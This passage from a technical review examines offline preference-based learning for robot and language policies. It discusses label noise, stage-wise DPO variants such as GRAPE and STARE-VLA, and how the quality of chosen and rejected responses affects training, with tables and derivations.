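| Pen, cloned | 75.1 | 14.4 | 89.0 |
| Button Press Topdown | 50.4 | 70.0 | 71.2 |

FB-PbRL did best on the cloned pen data, tied with LiRE on the button task and scored somewhat below DPPO on the human demonstrations. LiRE needs repeated comparisons of the same segments to build its lists, so its pen scores are weak evidence of how well it would work with suitable labels. The basic version of FB-PbRL did poorly on the pen task, so its pen scores come from a modified version. One addition was FlowBC, a form of behaviour cloning, so some of the score may come from copying the recordings.

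### When most labels contradict the simulator

Yang and colleagues found that 60% of the pen labels for the human demonstrations contradicted the simulator's reward, as did 55% of those for the cloned data. They call these contradictions noise and conclude that the quality of the human labels was the main limit on their method's performance.

Experiments on the four-legged robot, in which scripted labels were flipped at random, support this. FB-PbRL's average return declined gradually, and with 20% of labels flipped it still beat the earlier methods. As the flip rate approached 50%, where labels carry no information, performance dropped for both FB-PbRL and DPPO, and the gap between them shrank. In a separate test on a two-legged walker, performance stayed mostly stable until the flip rate reached 20%.

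But random flips are a poor model of the pen labels. A labeller who understands the task but makes careless mistakes should contradict the reward less than half the time, and one who guesses should contradict it about half the time. A true rate of 60% would mean people systematically preferred what the simulator scores lower. Chance could explain some of the excess in a small set. With 100 labels, guessing would produce at least 60 contradictions about 3% of the time and at least 55 about 18% of the time.

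If the excess is real, people may have judged the clips by a different standard from the simulator's. A viewer might prefer a steady grip, while the simulator rewards a pen that briefly passes through the right angle. The total reward in a short clip can also poorly predict what happens next, as with the car that hasn't yet hit the wall. Mistakes in recording the labels could also explain the excess. It would help to know who the labellers were and what they were told, but Yang and colleagues credit the pen labels to Kim and colleagues, whose paper describes no labels for that task.

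Asking several people about the same pairs, and asking each person twice, would help separate error from a different standard. Careless answers would vary, while a shared standard would produce the same answer each time even when the simulator disagreed. The comparison of crowd and scripted labels offers another clue. With implicit Q-learning and a single-step reward network, Yuan and colleagues got these scores on the pen task:

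| Dataset | True reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, human demonstrations | 78.5 | 50.2 | 57.3 |
| Pen, cloned | 83.4 | 59.9 | 62.9 |

The scripted labels follow the simulator's reward, yet they did no better than the crowd's. This makes it less likely that contradictions with the simulator are limiting scores on this task, although the method is different and these may not be the labels that Yang and colleagues checked. It is also unclear how much the labels contributed to FB-PbRL's scores of 70 and 89. Training on the same recordings with shuffled labels would show this.

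### Shared labels and linked kinds of quality

DPPO, CPL and STAR all used the same human labels from Kim and colleagues, so agreement between their results does not independently confirm that the methods work with people in general. If those labellers shared a habit, such as favouring a smooth gait, every method trained on their labels would learn it too. The crowd collection has more labellers, but its instructions and filter pushed them towards the standard of one group of experts.

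The quality of the behaviour can also affect the quality of the labels. In a medium-expert set, half of all random pairs match an expert clip with a mediocre one, which is usually easy to judge. Medium-replay pairs can be harder, because both clips may show a half-trained robot stumbling in different ways. A person who takes equal care with both sets could still make more mistakes on the medium-replay pairs. The gap between CPL's scores on the two Walker2D sets could therefore reflect the quality of the behaviour, the number of labels or their accuracy.

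Yuan and colleagues' three stages of instruction could help separate these effects, because they produced increasingly accurate labels from people judging the same task. Training a policy on each set of labels, with the recordings and the compared pairs held fixed, would measure how much human label errors worsen the policy. Repeating this on recordings with different shares of good behaviour would show whether label errors do more harm when good behaviour is scarcer.

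## Tests on large robot and language models

Most policies in the earlier experiments started with random settings or with behaviour cloned from the same recordings. A large pretrained model, by contrast, has already learned from a huge collection of text, images or robot demonstrations, and its developers then fine-tune it with supervised training on demonstrations of the tasks they want. Training on preference pairs comes last, and the pairs are often made from the model's own successes and failures. Because the comparisons only have to correct a policy that already works some of the time, a few dozen pairs can be enough to improve it.

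### Scoring a trajectory against a frozen reference

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, adapted Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) to robots. Their policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs the robot's next action. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy after supervised training. For a whole trajectory $\zeta$, the best policy satisfies the same equation as for language models:

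$$r(\zeta)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(\zeta)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta)}+\beta\log Z$$

$Z$ is the same for all trajectories with the same instruction and starting state, so it cancels when two of them are compared. A trajectory's probability also depends on how the environment responds to each action, but the response is equally likely under both policies, so it cancels too. Only the actions remain in the score:

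$$S(\zeta)=\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S(\zeta^+)-S(\zeta^-))}}\right]$$

Suppose $\beta=1$, and the summed log-probability of the actions under the reference is −5 for a success and −5.5 for a failure. The policy starts out identical to the reference, so both scores are 0 and the predicted probability of the label is 0.5. If training changes the policy's sums to −4 and −6, the scores become 1 and −0.5, and the probability rises to 0.82. The loss still depends only on the difference between the scores, so likelihood displacement can occur even with a reference.

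The derivation is exact only if the environment is deterministic. If outcomes are partly random, the ideal distribution would contain lucky outcomes more often than any choice of actions can produce them.

### Choosing pairs from the robot's own runs

For the real-robot test, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 320 demonstrations. They ran it five times on each of 15 tasks, which produced a preference set of only 30 trajectories. The resulting policy succeeded in 50.3% of 300 attempts across 30 tasks, compared with 32.3% for the supervised model and 39.3% for a version of DPO that compares single steps.

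They built each pair from the highest- and lowest-scoring of the five runs. A run's score combined whether it succeeded, how probable the policy considered it, and a set of costs for each stage of the task, which a language model had written. To find out how much this ranking mattered, they changed it and retrained the policy in a simulator called SimplerEnv:

| How the pairs were chosen | Average success (%) |
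|---|---|
| A random success and a random failure | 34.6 |
| Ranking without the success indicator | 34.4 |
| Ranking without the stage costs | 36.8 |
| Ranking without the policy's own probability | 38.6 |
| Full ranking | 43.1 |

The supervised model succeeded about 30% of the time, judging by the relative improvement that Zhang and colleagues report. Random pairs of successes and failures therefore added about 5 points, and better pairs added more than 8 further points. The random pairs already had a success on the preferred side, so the result also depends on which success the policy learns from.

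The ranking can also change what the policy learns to do. When Zhang and colleagues changed the costs to penalize collisions more strictly, the real robot's collision rate fell to 29.8%, compared with 38.6% for a policy trained for task completion and 53.3% for the supervised model. Its success rate was 54.3%, about 4 percentage points lower than the task-completion policy's.

GRAPE collects new runs after each round of training, so it is not strictly offline. But two further rounds raised the success rate in simulation only from 43.1% to 44.9%, so nearly all of the gain came from the first batch.

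### Comparing one stage at a time

A label on a whole run doesn't show which part led to it. *STARE-VLA* (Xu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by splitting each run into stages, such as reaching for an object, grasping it, carrying it and placing it. Simple geometric rules mark the boundaries; for example, grasping begins when the gripper touches the object. The paper's method, STA-TPO, compares two runs on a stage only if the robot completed the previous stage. Each stage has its own logistic loss, and the total loss is their average.

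Suppose each run has two equally long stages, reaching and grasping, and the preferred run already leads by 4 on reaching but by 0 on grasping. The average lead over the whole run is 2, so with $\beta=1$ the push on every action is only 0.12. With a separate loss for each stage, the push is 0.02 for reaching and 0.5 for grasping, where the policy still has something to learn.

STA-TPO also measures a cost $\ell_k$ for each stage, such as the average distance between the gripper and the object, and subtracts it from the stage's score. Xu and colleagues state that this biases updates towards the stages where the two runs differ most, but the formula they print does the opposite. The costs do not depend on the policy, so a high cost for the rejected run only widens the gap between the two scores, which makes the update smaller. With $\beta=1$ and no other difference, a weighted cost gap of 2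 reduces the weight on the update from 0.5 to 0.12. Reversing the sign of the cost term would raise it to 0.88. Their code may differ from the formula, but any benefit of the printed version more likely comes from splitting the runs into stages than from the costs.

They tested OpenVLA and a second robot model, Pi0.5, in SimplerEnv and in another simulator, ManiSkill3. On ManiSkill3, each task had 100 demonstrations for supervised training and 50 preference pairs. These are average success rates in per cent over four tasks in each simulator:

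| Model and simulator | Supervised start | Whole-trajectory DPO | STA-TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 41.7 | 43.9 | 51.6 |
| Pi0.5, SimplerEnv | 57.1 | 53.6 | 60.5 |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | 15.0 | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| Pi0.5, ManiSkill3 | 24.6 | 22.6 | 27.7 |

(The paper prints 25.6 for the last supervised average, but its four task scores average 24.6.)

STA-TPO beat the whole-trajectory method in all four rows, but with Pi0.5 it beat the supervised model it started from by only 3.4 points in SimplerEnv and 3.1 in ManiSkill3. With OpenVLA in SimplerEnv, more than two thirds of its lead over the whole-trajectory method came from stacking cubes, where success rose from 22.7% to 43.7%. Stacking requires accurate grasping and release, and Xu and colleagues found the largest gains in those two stages.

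The smaller differences are doubtful because of how the checkpoints were selected. Xu and colleagues tested both preference methods every 1,000 steps for 50,000 steps and reported the best result. If each test used 300 attempts per task, picking the highest-scoring of 50 equally good checkpoints could add about 3 points by chance. That is more than the whole-trajectory method's 2.2-point gain with OpenVLA in SimplerEnv.

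The whole-trajectory method also did much worse here than in GRAPE's own tests, and it made Pi0.5 worse than it had been after supervised training. One difference is that Xu and colleagues built the SimplerEnv pairs from runs of Octo, an earlier robot model whose two versions succeed 16% and 30% of the time on these tasks. Pairs from a weak model may include few of the mistakes that a stronger model makes.

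STARE-VLA reaches its 98.0% success rate in SimplerEnv only after a further training stage in which the robot practises in the simulator. An earlier method that relies on such practice reached 92.5% without stage-aware training. Fifty offline pairs per task are therefore a poor substitute for practice when a simulator is available.

### Adding imitation and more comparisons

*VL-DPO* (2026) tests the combination of preference and imitation losses on driving. The policy proposes a path for the car over the next few seconds, and a vision-language model compares candidate paths. The imitation loss trains the policy to copy the path that people rated best. The table shows a score based on human preferences, where higher is better, and the average distance from a reference path over five seconds.

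| Training | Preference score | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.29 | 3.11 |
| Comparisons by the vision-language model only | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation and human comparisons | 8.01 | 2.67 |

Training on comparisons alone improved the preference score slightly but moved the paths 0.7 metres further from the reference. Imitation alone did better on both measures, which strongly supports using a positive-feedback term when someone has picked out a good example for every scene.

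The combined method's preference score rose further when comparisons from the vision-language model replaced the human ones. *VL-DPO* attributes this gain to the quantity and consistency of the model's comparisons. People supplied only three pairs per scene, while the model supplied up to 11. But the labeller changed along with the number of pairs, so the result can't show how much the extra pairs helped.

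*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model to label the data, but drops the frozen reference. The robot model writes a short description of its next sub-task and then acts on it. Wulff and colleagues sample several outputs, score how well each description matches the images and actions, and train on the best and worst. Their loss, SimPO, uses the average log-probability per word and requires the preferred output's average to exceed the other's by a fixed margin. The update stays large until the difference reaches that margin, which is the effect STARE-VLA's costs were meant to have. Wulff and colleagues report trajectories comparable to those from full supervised training. However, the preference loss updates only the part of the model that writes the descriptions, so this result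 is little evidence about learning actions from comparisons.

### Whether the chosen responses matter most

Language models make it easier to vary one side of a pair at a time, because a prompt can have many responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, used a reward model to sort five responses to each prompt from best to worst, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different combinations. The table shows the results of training on about 42,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges the answers and the score corrects for their length.

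| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised start, no pairs | | 12.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while varying the rejected response changed it by at most 2.9 points. The effect depends on the test, since scores on a set of school mathematics problems stayed between 78.6 and 80.8 for all seven combinations of chosen and rejected responses.

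Improving the chosen response while keeping the worst one as the rejected response also widens the gap between them, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was roughly constant, while a wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were exactly the same. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that pairs with the largest gap in reward worked best for a model that answers questions about images. The two results are compatible, because pairs with the largest gap will often have better chosen responses too.

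Rejected responses can still matter. In another test, Pan and colleagues mixed in rejected responses that the model itself had generated. With good chosen responses, a 10% share of these raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than any they got by changing the quality of the rejected response. With poor chosen responses, the same change added only about 2 points. A rejected response may be more useful when it shows a mistake that the model makes.

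Their theory gives a reason to expect the chosen responses to dominate. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses, and the two are drawn independently, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

When $\beta=1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, their distribution $\pi_l$ cancels with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the policy matches the chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that one can't reasonably expect the policy to do much better than those responses.

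This ceiling is less firm than it looks. Suppose 10% of the reference's responses are good, 19% of the chosen ones are, and the rejected ones come from the reference, so 10% of them are good too. With $\beta=1$, the formula gives a policy whose responses are good 19% of the time. If only 1% of the rejected responses are good, that share rises to 72%. With $\beta=0.1$, which is within the commonly used range, it exceeds 99% even in the first case. Real training falls well short of the perfect fit these figures assume, but they show that training on comparisons can filter out poor responses from a mixed chosen set, whereas copying the chosen responses reproduces the mixture.

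Supervised training on the best UltraFeedback responses did almost as well as DPO with the best and worst responses, reaching a win rate of 35.8% against 36.5%. On a smaller dataset, the figures were 18.7% and 20.9%. In the robot-stacking experiment of Abdolmaleki and colleagues, by contrast, most of the gain came from rejected steps. This is probably because the stacking data contained few good examples to copy, by design, whereas the best of five responses would be good 41% of the time even if only 10% of responses were good.

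### Wrong labels and two measures of success

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four language datasets and trained reward models on them. They report that performance was unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, but their results show some loss of accuracy at 30%. With that share flipped, the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy, and 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90%. Random guessing, which is right half the time, would also keep much of the peak. If the peak accuracy is 70%, guessing keeps 71% of it, and a model that keeps 78.9% is right only 55% of the time.

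Accuracy stays high because it depends only on which response gets the higher score. If the true chance of preferring a response is 0.95, flipping 30% of the labels lowers the observed chance to 0.68, but the order stays the same. Shen and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as they flipped more labels. As noted earlier, shrinking the gaps this way can change which policy looks best. They trained no policies, so their study can't show how much label errors harm a policy.

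In a later study, *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, with DPO and measured both accuracy and win rate. They flipped labels according to features of each pair, such as response length, so the errors clustered on particular kinds of pairs. In the table, accuracy is how often DPO's own scores rank a clean test pair correctly. The win rate is how often the policy's answers are preferred to those of the supervised model it started from, so 50% means no improvement.

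| Labels flipped | HH_Golden accuracy (%) | HH_Golden win rate (%) | UltraFeedback accuracy (%) | UltraFeedback win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9 | 87.0 | 68.2 | 67.0 |
| 10% | 93.5 | 34.1 | 61.8 | 60.1 |
| 20% | 83.5 | 30.0 | 58.6 | 56.4 |
| 30% | 73.3 | 21.1 | 55.4 | 64.7 |
| 40% | 58.6 | 26.9 | 51.9 | 64.4 |

Ranking accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the policy's answers. On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 5 points but made the policy worse than the supervised model it started from. On UltraFeedback, the policy still beat its starting model when its rankings were barely better than chance.

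Flipped labels also hurt larger models. Mistral-7B's win rate after DPO was 45.8% with 20% of UltraFeedback labels flipped and 35.4% with 40% flipped. Llama-3.1-8B had higher win rates, at 62.9% and 56.1%.

Xu and colleagues extend the flip-rate correction to errors that vary between pairs by learning a separate flip probability for each pair from its features. With 40% of labels flipped, this method raised Mistral's win rate to 59.0% and Pythia's on HH_Golden to 78.6%. The test suits the method, though, because a rule based on such features determined which labels to flip, and human errors may not follow a rule that the method can learn.

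### What depends on the pretrained start

Pan and colleagues' formula also shows how much the result of training on the same pairs can depend on the starting policy. In the earlier case, 19% of preferred and 1% of rejected examples are good. With $\beta=1$, training on these multiplies the odds of good behaviour by about 23. A policy that starts out good half the time would reach 96%, one that starts at 10% would reach 72%, and one that starts at 1% would reach only 19%. A small preference set should therefore help a robot policy cloned from mostly poor recordings much less than it helps a pretrained model.

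GRAPE's derivation also requires both trajectories to start in the same state, which is easy to arrange when the researchers run the robot themselves. Two segments cut at random from recordings usually start in different states, so $Z$ no longer cancels. If labellers judge by return, a segment may win because the robot started next to the goal, and training would still favour its actions. CPL can compare segments with different starts because it assumes people judge by regret.

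Using the policy's own mistakes is harder still with a fixed dataset, because someone has to run the supervised policy and label the results before preference training begins. GRAPE improved only slightly after the first round, which suggests that one batch of labeled results may be enough, at least for a policy that already succeeds fairly often.

Splitting runs into stages does not require a pretrained model, but it may add less to segment-based learning. A 64-step segment often covers only one or two stages, so its label already applies to a smaller part of the task. The rules for detecting stages also use gripper and object positions, which camera recordings may not include.

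The gap between ranking accuracy and policy performance is likely to be at least as large in robot control as in language models, because a robot's reward model scores single steps that an offline algorithm can recombine, while a language reward model usually scores a complete response. In the six-state example of Tu and colleagues, the reward model ranked every recorded route correctly, but the policy still took a worse route.
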